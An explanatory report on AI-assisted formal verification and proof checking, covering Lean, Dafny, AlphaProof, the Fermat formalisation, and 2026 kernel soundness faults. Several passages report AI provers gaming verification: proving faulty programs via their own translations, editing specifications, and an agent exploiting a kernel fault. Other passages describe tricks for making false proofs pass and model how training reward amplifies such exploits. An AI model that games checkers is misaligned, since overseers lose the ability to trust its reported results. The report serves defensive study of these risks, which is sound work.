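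Lahiri measured how often an agent proves false claims when nothing restrains it. He used 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones, each with a specification. An agent that both translated the programs into Dafny and wrote the proofs "proved" 98% of the programs in each group. Dafny may have made no errors, since it checked only the agent's translation. Lahiri then separated the two stages, hid the goal from the agent during translation, and stopped it from changing the translated program during the proof search. This version gave fewer answers, but 92% of them were right. Most of its errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs the program had to handle.

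*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a reward that penalizes altering the specification or adding assumptions. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and a partial proof of it scores between 0 and 1. A complete proof of an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. Adding an assumption brings the score to −2 or lower, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. The training also fixes in advance what must be proved, so the model gets no reward for proving a trivial invariant such as "true". On unseen Dafny programs, where the model had to write both the code and the proof, this training raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for training that rewarded only complete success.

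## Learned proof search and the kernel of a proof assistant

Verus and Dafny send their proof obligations to an SMT solver, so their users have to trust a large program. A proof assistant requires less trust because every proof must pass a check by its small kernel, so a model can use any method to search for the proof.

### From a statement to an accepted proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, where ∧ means "and":

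```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

P and Q are any two statements, and h names the assumption that both hold. The goal, Q ∧ P, follows the last colon of the first line. The lines after "by" are tactics, small programs that work on the current goals. The first tactic splits the goal into two, Q and P. The second proves Q with the right half of h, and the third proves P with the left half.

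Lean runs the tactics to build a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument:

```
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) => @And.intro Q P h.right h.left
```

This term is a function that turns any proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P". And.intro is the rule that joins two proofs into a proof of an "and" statement. The user didn't type the Q and P after And.intro, because Lean fills in such details during elaboration, the step that translates the user's text into full formal expressions and runs the tactics.

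In Lean, a statement is a type and its proofs are the terms of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type "whole number". To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement:

1. By assumption, h has type P ∧ Q.
2. So h.right has type Q, and h.left has type P.
3. "And.intro Q P" needs a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. It has both, so the whole expression has type Q ∧ P, as the theorem requires.

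If a model writes "exact h.left" where the goal is Q, the elaborator reports that h.left proves P instead. If a buggy tactic skipped this check and built a term with the two halves of h in the wrong order, the kernel would reject the term at step 3.

*Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so the proof must supply a suitable k. If a model supplies 2, the right-hand side is 5 and Lean rejects the proof. The theorem is still true, since k = 1 works.

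The table shows which mistakes are harmless:

| Part | Job in the first example | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model or user | Choose the tactics | No proof, or a longer one |
| Tactics | Build the proof term | The kernel rejects a bad term |
| Elaborator, on the proof | Fill in Q and P after And.intro | The kernel rejects a bad term |
| Elaborator, on the statement | Turn "Q ∧ P" into a formal type | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
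| Kernel | Compare the term with the statement | Lean may accept a false theorem |

The kernel also accepts proofs that rest on unproved axioms, including Lean's placeholder "sorry", so somebody has to check separately which axioms a proof uses.

### Two kernel designs

HOL Light and Isabelle follow Milner's LCF design, in which only the kernel can create a theorem. To prove the same statement in HOL Light, a program calls a series of functions, each of which returns a theorem. The assumptions of each theorem stand before the sign ⊢:

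| Function | Theorem it returns |
|---|---|
| ASSUME | P ∧ Q ⊢ P ∧ Q |
| CONJUNCT2 | P ∧ Q ⊢ Q |
| CONJUNCT1 | P ∧ Q ⊢ P |
| CONJ | P ∧ Q ⊢ Q ∧ P |
| DISCH | ⊢ P ∧ Q ⇒ Q ∧ P |

Of the functions used here, only ASSUME is one of HOL Light's ten basic rules. The others, including CONJ, are ordinary code that calls the basic rules, so a bug in them can't produce a false theorem. If the program passes the two halves of the conjunction to CONJ in the wrong order, it gets "P ∧ Q ⊢ P ∧ Q", which is true but isn't the goal.

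An LCF system confines the search to legal steps, like a solver whose model acts only at choice points. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) instead let tactics build any term, which the kernel then checks, so the proof term serves as a certificate. A second program can recheck a stored term without running the tactics or the model that chose them. To recheck an Isabelle proof, people normally rerun its script in Isabelle, although some LCF systems can record their inference steps for export. The LCF design relies on the programming language to stop other code from forging theorems, and this reliance matters more when a model writes that code.

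### Choosing lemmas and rebuilding the proof

Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained more than 270,000 theorems in May 2026, according to de Moura's talk. A prover that tried to use all of them at once would drown in irrelevant conclusions, so one early use of machine learning was to select the relevant ones. Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer works like this:

1. A selector, which can be a trained model, picks perhaps a few hundred lemmas that seem relevant to the goal.
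2. Sledgehammer translates the goal and the lemmas for external provers such as E and Vampire.
3. If one of them finds a proof, it returns the few lemmas it used.
4. A prover inside Isabelle proves the goal again from those lemmas, and every step goes through the kernel.

The last step, proof reconstruction, prevents errors in the first three from causing the proof assistant to accept an invalid proof. The search fails if the selector misses a necessary lemma. If information lost in translation lets the external prover derive something false, reconstruction fails. The final script names only the useful lemmas, so it can be rerun without the selector or the external prover.

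### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

A more ambitious approach has a model propose the tactics. OpenAI's GPT-f did this in 2020 and was the first system to contribute machine-generated proofs to a formal library, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prove2Me*. Later systems combined predicted tactics with tree search, which tries several tactics in each state and returns to promising states when others fail.

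Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), took this approach furthest. Its three-billion-parameter network reads the current goals and assumptions, proposes tactics as text and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new state. A tactic does not count as a step if it fails or leaves a "sorry" in the proof. The kernel checks the finished proof term.

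AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the hardest part counts towards the value. If one part needs 3 more tactics and the other 10, the value is −10 rather than the sum, −13. This encourages the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
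2. It learned to imitate people's tactics from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib.
3. It practised on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had produced from one million problems in ordinary language. For each problem, AlphaProof tried to find either a proof or a disproof, and the network learned from the attempts that Lean verified.

Many of the translated problems didn't match their originals, but this did no harm because the network can learn from proving or refuting any formal statement, even a mistranslated one. Training on these problems took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days.

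For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to train while solving them. It generated simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem and practised on those. Hubert and colleagues compare the results with earlier systems on miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, and on a reserved part of PutnamBench, which comes from an undergraduate competition:

| System | miniF2F | Reserved PutnamBench problems |
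|---|---|---|
| GPT-f with repeated training on its own proofs | 36.6% | – |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes per problem | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days per problem | 99.6% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used a corrected version of miniF2F, so the first column is only a rough comparison.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, each after two or three days of this extra training. One of the three was the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof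 quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

### Whole proofs and error messages

The strongest provers of 2026 mostly use general language models, which write long sections of proof and use Lean's error messages to correct them. Baldur, an earlier system, introduced the idea of writing a complete proof at once instead of searching tactic by tactic.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a simple loop can prove theorems. The model edits a Lean file, and after every edit Lean returns the errors and the remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib and test fragments, so it selects its own lemmas. When it submits the file, a separate validator checks the proof against the original statement and rejects placeholders and added axioms. If the proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and tries again until it succeeds or the money runs out.

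With one run per problem, h1 achieved these results:

| Test | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 |
| IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 |
| FATE-X: algebra at the level of PhD exams or above | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 of 100 |
| FC100-solved: research conjectures with known solutions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 of 100 |
| FormalQualBench: theorems at the level of PhD exams | GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 23 |

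Moalla and colleagues say that only 670 of the problems in PutnamBench are solvable. But *Numina Fuse* (2026) notes that five other provers are reported to have solved all 672. Corrections to two faulty problem statements could explain the difference. Either way, the number of problems solved no longer distinguishes the best provers on this benchmark, though how much they spend still does.

Those costs have fallen fast. AlphaProof solved 50 of the FC100-solved problems. In h1, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved as many with a limit of about $0.30 per problem. The loop also settled eight of 236 problems that a public collection listed as open, including one about the existence of a highly entangled quantum state.

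The program surrounding the model still affects results. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an older loop but better in h1 at the same budget, because it used h1's tools and stored context more efficiently.

### Splitting a theorem among agents

A team of agents can divide the work of proving a large theorem by splitting it into lemmas. Chen, Lu and colleagues built the platform Prove2Me for this. It stores each statement separately from its proofs. To split a theorem T, an agent submits a sketch, which is a proof of T that relies on lemmas A and B that may still be unproved. Lean checks that A and B imply T, and other agents then work on A and B, which they can split again. The platform marks T as proved once A and B are proved.

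A badly chosen lemma A can't make the proof of T unsound. If A is false, nobody can prove it, so T remains open until somebody proves it another way. Chen and colleagues therefore have people review only the final goal, the definitions and the main milestones, and let agents add any other lemmas without review.

Checking each piece separately can miss circular reasoning. Suppose lemmas A and B both state that 0 = 1, the proof of A cites B, and the proof of B cites A. Each proof passes its own check, but neither lemma is true. Somebody has to confirm that the lemmas don't depend on each other in a circle, or compile everything as a single project, where Lean rejects circular dependencies.

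Moalla and colleagues found that splitting a proof among agents is often unnecessary. Using the same DeepSeek model, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems with one long run per problem, at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which assigns lemmas to separate agents, solved 597 in four attempts at $1.47 each. But the longest proof h1 produced had 7,124 lines, and some theorems need far longer proofs.

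### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. They produced 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500.

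People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, apart from making occasional requests, such as to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. But according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, whose graph of statements showed each agent what remained to be proved. This is consistent with the results for h1, since the finished proof is more than a thousand times as long as h1's longest.

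The agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it. About 90 minutes before the end, one agent found that it had approved a false lemma because it had assumed that two maps are equal if they agree after multiplication by r. The same assumption fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. The checks saved work but added nothing to soundness, because Lean would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

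When the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the team to call it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", because the platform had checked each piece separately. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single Lean project. This build would have failed if the proof had contained a placeholder or used any axioms beyond Lean's standard three. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and an independent kernel accepted the proof.

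The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. By comparison, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London received a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise the theorem.

### Proving that Rust code is correct

The same division of labour works for software. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, applied it to cryptographic code written in Rust. Their pipeline has four stages:

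1. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. People write the specification or take it from a Lean library.
3. People and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs.
4. The Lean kernel checks every proof, whoever wrote it.

One verified function decides how much a round of a cryptographic protocol shrinks a problem. Its result must not exceed a fixed maximum or the distance to the final size. The theorems for these two limits were placeholders until Aleph proved them in February 2026. The function returns the smaller of two values, so Aleph first proved a helper lemma that if r is the smaller of a and b, then r ≤ b. For the second limit, Aleph also had to assume that the current size exceeds the final one, since otherwise the program's subtraction would fail.

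A proof that passes the kernel shows that the Lean translation meets its specification, but not that the translation matches the Rust code. Klaus and colleagues report that other researchers have found mismatches in Hax, one of the two translation tools. Klaus's team used Hax only for simple functions that it translates reliably. The second theorem, as printed, also covers only calls in which no further input is due, although the function handles calls in which more input is due as well.

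Two theorems are too few to measure how good the provers are. In informal experiments, the provers also did well on simple arithmetic and following the branches of a program. People still had to find loop invariants, prove harder algebraic identities and decide what to assume about outside code. Klaus and colleagues expected this division of work to shift, and the results for newer models in Verus suggest that it has.

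### What an accepted proof can lack

The kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. Claude's own assessment of the Fermat proof, which Anthropic includes in the companion document, lists several other shortcomings. The published files have no comments, and more than 900 of them exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. The project's documentation says nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics.

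The proof is also hard to reuse. About two in five theorem statements in its files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Many of the famous theorems in the proof appear only in the restricted form it needs, while Mathlib's maintainers want general versions. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

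Buzzard nevertheless told Anthropic that such machine-written work is now robust enough to build on. This proof supports his claim, since it contains thousands of results that build on one another. But maintaining a theorem requires working with its proof, while building on it requires only the statement. According to The Next Web, Mathlib does not accept AI reviews and already has around 3,000 open contributions, so finding people to read the code is now a bigger obstacle than producing it.

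A valid proof also doesn't have to contain a new idea. Buzzard said the Fermat formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics, and he had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%. For him, the achievement is that machines can now formalise thousands of pages of existing literature.

A proof term lists the library theorems it uses but does not record where its ideas came from. This omission became a serious problem in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof within 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

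The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), they had a Lean-verified proof of their own by 22 August and were turning the machine's arguments into readable papers. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems.

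OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It acknowledges that the pair were first on one related problem, and can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The Lean proof can't settle whether it did, because the proof would be equally valid either way. In the same month, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics.

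A committee of physicists made a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but that the earlier work the construction relies on "is not properly credited".

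## Checking Lean proofs from untrusted sources, and faults in the checkers

To check a Lean proof that a model wrote, people usually have to run the model's code first. A Lean file can define its own notation and tactics, which run as programs while Lean builds the file. The kernel's result is of little use if one of those programs can change the statement that reaches the kernel or bypass the kernel.

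The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, but no code that exists only to get around the checks. The guide counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, even without harmful intent, because training that rewards accepted proofs can teach a model any method of getting them accepted.

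### What a successful build leaves open

A build succeeds when Lean gets through every file without an error, and this can happen even if nobody has proved the theorem. The simplest way involves the placeholder "sorry", which lets people outline an argument before they fill in the details:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem headline : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

Lean prints a warning about the first line but no error. The second line contains no placeholder, so the editor marks it with the same blue ticks as a real theorem. In a project with thousands of files, a reader can easily miss the warning.

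A file can also redefine notation so that a line that looks like a famous conjecture means something trivial. The kernel then correctly accepts a proof of the trivial statement. Low-level code can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, or edit other files on the computer, including the one that contains the statement. Once hostile code has taken over the machine, any later check run on it is largely unreliable.

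lean4checker catches the simpler tricks. It reads the compiled files and rechecks every proof in them with the kernel. But it assumes that the files are well formed, and an attacker can write malformed ones. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), which preserves the Lean community's online forum, James Hanson says lean4checker is only good for catching "basic environment hacking".

Much less can go wrong when the reader writes the statement and the kernel confirms that a particular proof term proves it. The submitted files then cannot affect what the result means, provided that the submission's code never runs where it could interfere.

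### Axioms and native evaluation

Even a kernel check is only as good as the axioms behind the proof, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. The command "#print axioms headline" lists all the axioms that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three:

- **propext**: two statements that imply each other are equal.
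- **Quot.sound**: if people define a new type by treating certain objects as the same, those objects are equal in the new type. For example, 1 and 13 become equal as hours on a 12-hour clock.
- **Classical.choice**: if a type has at least one member, we may pick one, even without a method for finding it.

These are standard assumptions in mathematics. In the example above, the list contains "sorryAx" instead, which shows that a proof is missing. Any other name means that the theorem is proved only if that extra axiom is true. Without this check, a submission could pass by declaring the theorem to be an axiom.

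Native evaluation also adds an axiom. Some proofs are mostly calculation, such as testing whether a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation by applying the logical definitions step by step, but this is slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. This can be much faster, but the trusted base then includes the compiler and any faster code that programmers have substituted for logical definitions. That code must always give the same result as the definition it replaces.

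In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a function in Lean whose compiled code did not match its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the company's staff came across the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The function cuts a piece out of a text. For some absurd requests, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, and native evaluation proved that it was not. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Trail of Bits could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the proof received blue ticks.

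Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The kernel was not at fault, and the trick was visible in the list of axioms, which contained an extra entry for native evaluation. Older versions of Lean used one axiom, Lean.trustCompiler, for all such proofs. Since version 4.29, each theorem that uses native evaluation has its own axiom. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a proof-checking service, explains how to permit all of these axioms by a pattern in their names, but advises against this for untrusted code because an attacker can give a false axiom a matching name.

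According to The Lean Language Reference, native evaluation is generally trustworthy inside established tactics, where the code is fixed and vetted. But external checkers don't have Lean's compiler, so they can't recheck such proofs. A proof from an untrusted source should therefore avoid native evaluation, even if this makes it slower to check.

### The recommended procedure

Lean's documentation recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built it to support a series of AI mathematics competitions. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute had said that such a tool could reject a few valid proofs it could not handle, but must never accept a false one.

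Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes the procedure:

1. The user writes the statement in a separate file, called the challenge, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The user must not have compiled the submission beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge.
2. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, which lets its code read files but write almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
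3. Another program, also in a sandbox, exports the definitions and proof terms as plain data.
4. Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem has the same statement as the challenge, and that every definition the statement uses is the same too.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
6. It sends the exported proofs through the Lean kernel, in a process that has never run the submission's code. If the user wishes, it also runs nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

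The submission's code runs only in step 2. From step 4 on, comparator treats the proof as data, much as a SAT proof checker reads a list of clauses without running the solver.

The user still has to trust comparator, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox is a concern because it has a known weakness, which the recommended command guards against and Linux 7.1 will fix. The user also has to trust that at least one of the two kernels is correct and that the challenge file contains the intended statement, which the next section discusses.

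Comparator offers less protection when a challenge requires an answer as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might leave a statement A blank and require a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to A. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a submitter can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator accepts this proof because every step is valid, so someone has to read the answer too.

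Compiling a large proof can take more memory than a reviewer has. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He recounts on Xena that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Few mathematicians have such a machine, and it would be better if outside reviewers didn't have to borrow one from the company whose work they are checking.

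Rechecking exported proofs can take much less work than building them, since it skips the tactics. On Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16 minutes and the fastest checker takes about one minute. One group with a large machine could therefore build and export a proof, and many others could recheck it against their own copy of the statement. Buzzard notes that nobody has yet run such tests systematically for the papers that OpenAI released in October, though he has no reason to expect failures.

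### The kernel faults of 2026

A kernel fault can defeat even this procedure, and in 2026 people began to use AI models to look for such faults. A kernel is unsound if it accepts a proof of "False", a statement that has no proof in a sound system and that implies every other statement. Stérin searched several kernels with Claude Opus 4.6 and found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean (a checker written in Lean itself) and none in the official Lean kernel. Finding none in the official kernel was weak evidence that it was sound, because people using other models did find faults there.

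Patrick Hulin found a fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the fault could only affect a kernel running in the same process as the hostile code. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so it was not affected.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was wrong, and the conjecture remained open. But the proof contained no "sorry", and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

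On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the fault lay in how the kernel handled nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To check a nested definition, the kernel first translates it into a simpler one. The translation dropped any parameter that the definition never used, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. The fix adds the missing check.

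Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. Isolation didn't help this time, because the exported data still contained the faulty definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the fault could defeat comparator.

Nanoda checked the parameter that the official kernel ignored. Its own fault was in the code for extracting a component from a structured object, which failed to verify the name of the object's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and a fix had appeared a week before the report about Lean. Kumar's proof combined the two faults by taking an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and putting it where the official kernel did not check. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

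Lean4lean failed for a simpler reason. Mario Carneiro wrote it in Lean but ported its treatment of these types from the official C++ kernel, so the port lacked the same check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the original and is not really independent.

Daniel Selsam, who had led the work on NeuroSAT and now works at OpenAI, then used the company's internal models to look for more faults. An initial search turned up several other programming mistakes in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed them all, and nanoda had caught every one. Selsam later reported three more ways to prove False, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes in the notes for the September release:

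| Part at fault | What went wrong | Repair | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past comparisons | The kernel chained earlier results together, so its answer could depend on which questions came before | The kernel stores each result separately | Rejected the false proofs |
| Test for whether a term is a proposition | If the kernel could not tell, it answered "no" and skipped a safeguard | The kernel rejects the term | Accepted the false proof |
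| Lean's runtime, which manages memory | A counter overflowed and corrupted stored data | The counter stays at its limit | Not affected |

The first of these faults arose even though the kernel's equality test never accepts a false equality. The test sometimes misses a true one, so it may accept that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. The kernel could therefore accept the last equality at one point in a proof, by chaining the first two results, and reject it at another. A carefully built input could turn this inconsistency into a contradiction.

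The same release added further safeguards. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for each new type instead of accepting them unchecked.

None of this gives much reason to doubt theorems already proved in Lean. Ordinary source code would not trigger the September faults, which needed deliberately constructed input, and people can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. The faults matter most for new proofs from a source that may be searching for such faults.

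### Search pressure and the value of a second kernel

Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Someone who checks a single proof can ignore this risk. But if a system makes a million independent attempts, the probability that at least one exploits the flaw is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

A million attempts is not many by current standards. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems.

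Suppose a second kernel must also accept the proof, and it has an independent flaw that an attempt is equally likely to exploit. The chance that one attempt exploits both flaws is then one in a trillion, and the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds is only about one in a million. One more check therefore seems to add enormous protection.

This calculation depends on independence. Let c be the probability that a proof that fools the first kernel also fools the second. Over a million attempts, the probability that at least one proof fools both is about 1 − e^(−c):

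| Value of c | Probability that some proof fools both kernels |
|---|---|
| One in a million (independent flaws) | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 100% (the same flaw) | 63% |

Using more than one checker gives much less protection if even a modest share of their faults overlap, and there is good evidence that some do. Lean4lean inherited the Collatz fault when it was ported from code that contained it. The faulty test for propositions is more worrying, because nanoda, a separate implementation, accepted the same false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this fault, so a port can sometimes catch an error that a separately written kernel misses.

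Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers in late 2026, in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL, but they aren't all independent. Some are variants of others, such as nanobruijn, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes as a modified copy of nanoda. Developers can also test their checkers against the same public collection of invalid proofs, so a good score is weaker evidence about faults that the collection doesn't cover. A new implementation may still fail the existing tests. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, a kernel that Claude Code wrote from scratch accepted two of the invalid proofs.

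A deliberate search weakens the argument further, even if the flaws are unrelated. An attacker can look for a flaw in each kernel separately and then build a proof that uses both. If each flaw takes about a million attempts to find, the whole search takes about two million attempts, instead of the trillion needed for a random attempt to exploit both at once. After a million attempts on each kernel, the probability of having found both flaws is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. The two flaws must also fit into one proof, as they did in the Collatz case.

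De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false disproof needed two distinct faults. This is reasonable for accidental errors, which are very unlikely to combine in this way, but less reassuring when capable models are looking for faults. Kumar believes the two faults were found so close together by coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggests instead that models had recently become strong enough to find the Lean fault. In either case, users need current versions of both kernels, because a published fault makes an old version much easier to attack.

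After the Collatz incident, Lean's developers began to track new versions of nanoda daily, but frequent updates carry their own risk. A commenter on Hacker News worries that a model trying to get a proof accepted might attack the checker's distribution instead of its logic, and expects such attempts to become much more common than exploits of kernel faults. Nobody has reported such an attack on nanoda, but the concern is reasonable because the safety of any kernel depends on the channel through which users obtain it.

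### When the checker is a training reward

A kernel that wrongly accepts a proof in ordinary use lets through one false theorem, but if its verdict is the reward for training a model, training also reinforces whatever the model did to get the proof accepted.

Consider a simple form of training. The model attempts many hard problems, the checker picks out the accepted proofs, and the model learns to produce attempts in the same proportions as those proofs. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, and that an exploit always succeeds but makes up only one in a million of the model's first attempts. If the honest success rate stays the same, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by a thousand:

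| Round of training completed | Share of attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Real training methods change a model more gradually, but in the same direction. The effect is strongest on the hardest problems. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, the ratio would only double in each round, and the exploit would need about 20 rounds to reach half of all attempts. The model's apparent progress on difficult theorems therefore needs the most checking.

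There is little public documentation of provers that learned to exploit a fault in Lean. The clearest hint comes from a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), where Yury Kudryashov wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently not put its final proofs through a normal Lean build, which would have exposed a problem with them. By this account, the weakness was in the checks around Lean, not in the kernel. The Verus agents that edited their specifications also exploited lax checks around the verifier, not an error in its logic.

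Recent evidence from deliberate searches is stronger. After Selsam reported the fault in the kernel's memory of past comparisons, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits for it. This shows that current models can turn a subtle kernel fault into a complete proof of a false statement, which training could then reward. It doesn't show that an ordinary prover would start using such exploits, because this agent was looking for them.

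Developers can reduce the danger by restricting what the model submits and by applying the strict checks during training as well as to published results. For example, the public benchmark in Reservoir's *lean eval* separates the files that contain the problem from those that the solver may edit, and runs both comparator and nanoda on each submission.

Training problems can also include statements that are known to be false. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the set-up has a fault, and the developers can stop training before the model learns from that proof. Systems such as AlphaProof, which try to disprove statements as well as prove them, can detect a fault without extra work when the checker accepts both a proof and a disproof of the same statement. These tests can reveal a flaw before the model learns to rely on it, but they can't rule out flaws that the model hasn't yet found.

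### How much belongs in the kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson questions Lean's design in response to the Collatz incident. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, but objects that systems like Lean put far more in the kernel than seems necessary. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, only systems with proof objects (also called proof terms) "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel".

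One commenter puts the kernel of HOL Light at about 500 lines in a single file, while Lean's fills a directory of C++ code. HOL Light has no built-in rules for trees, lists or recursive functions, so ordinary code outside the kernel constructs them from the basic rules. Lean's kernel handles such types directly, and the Collatz fault was in the code that does this.

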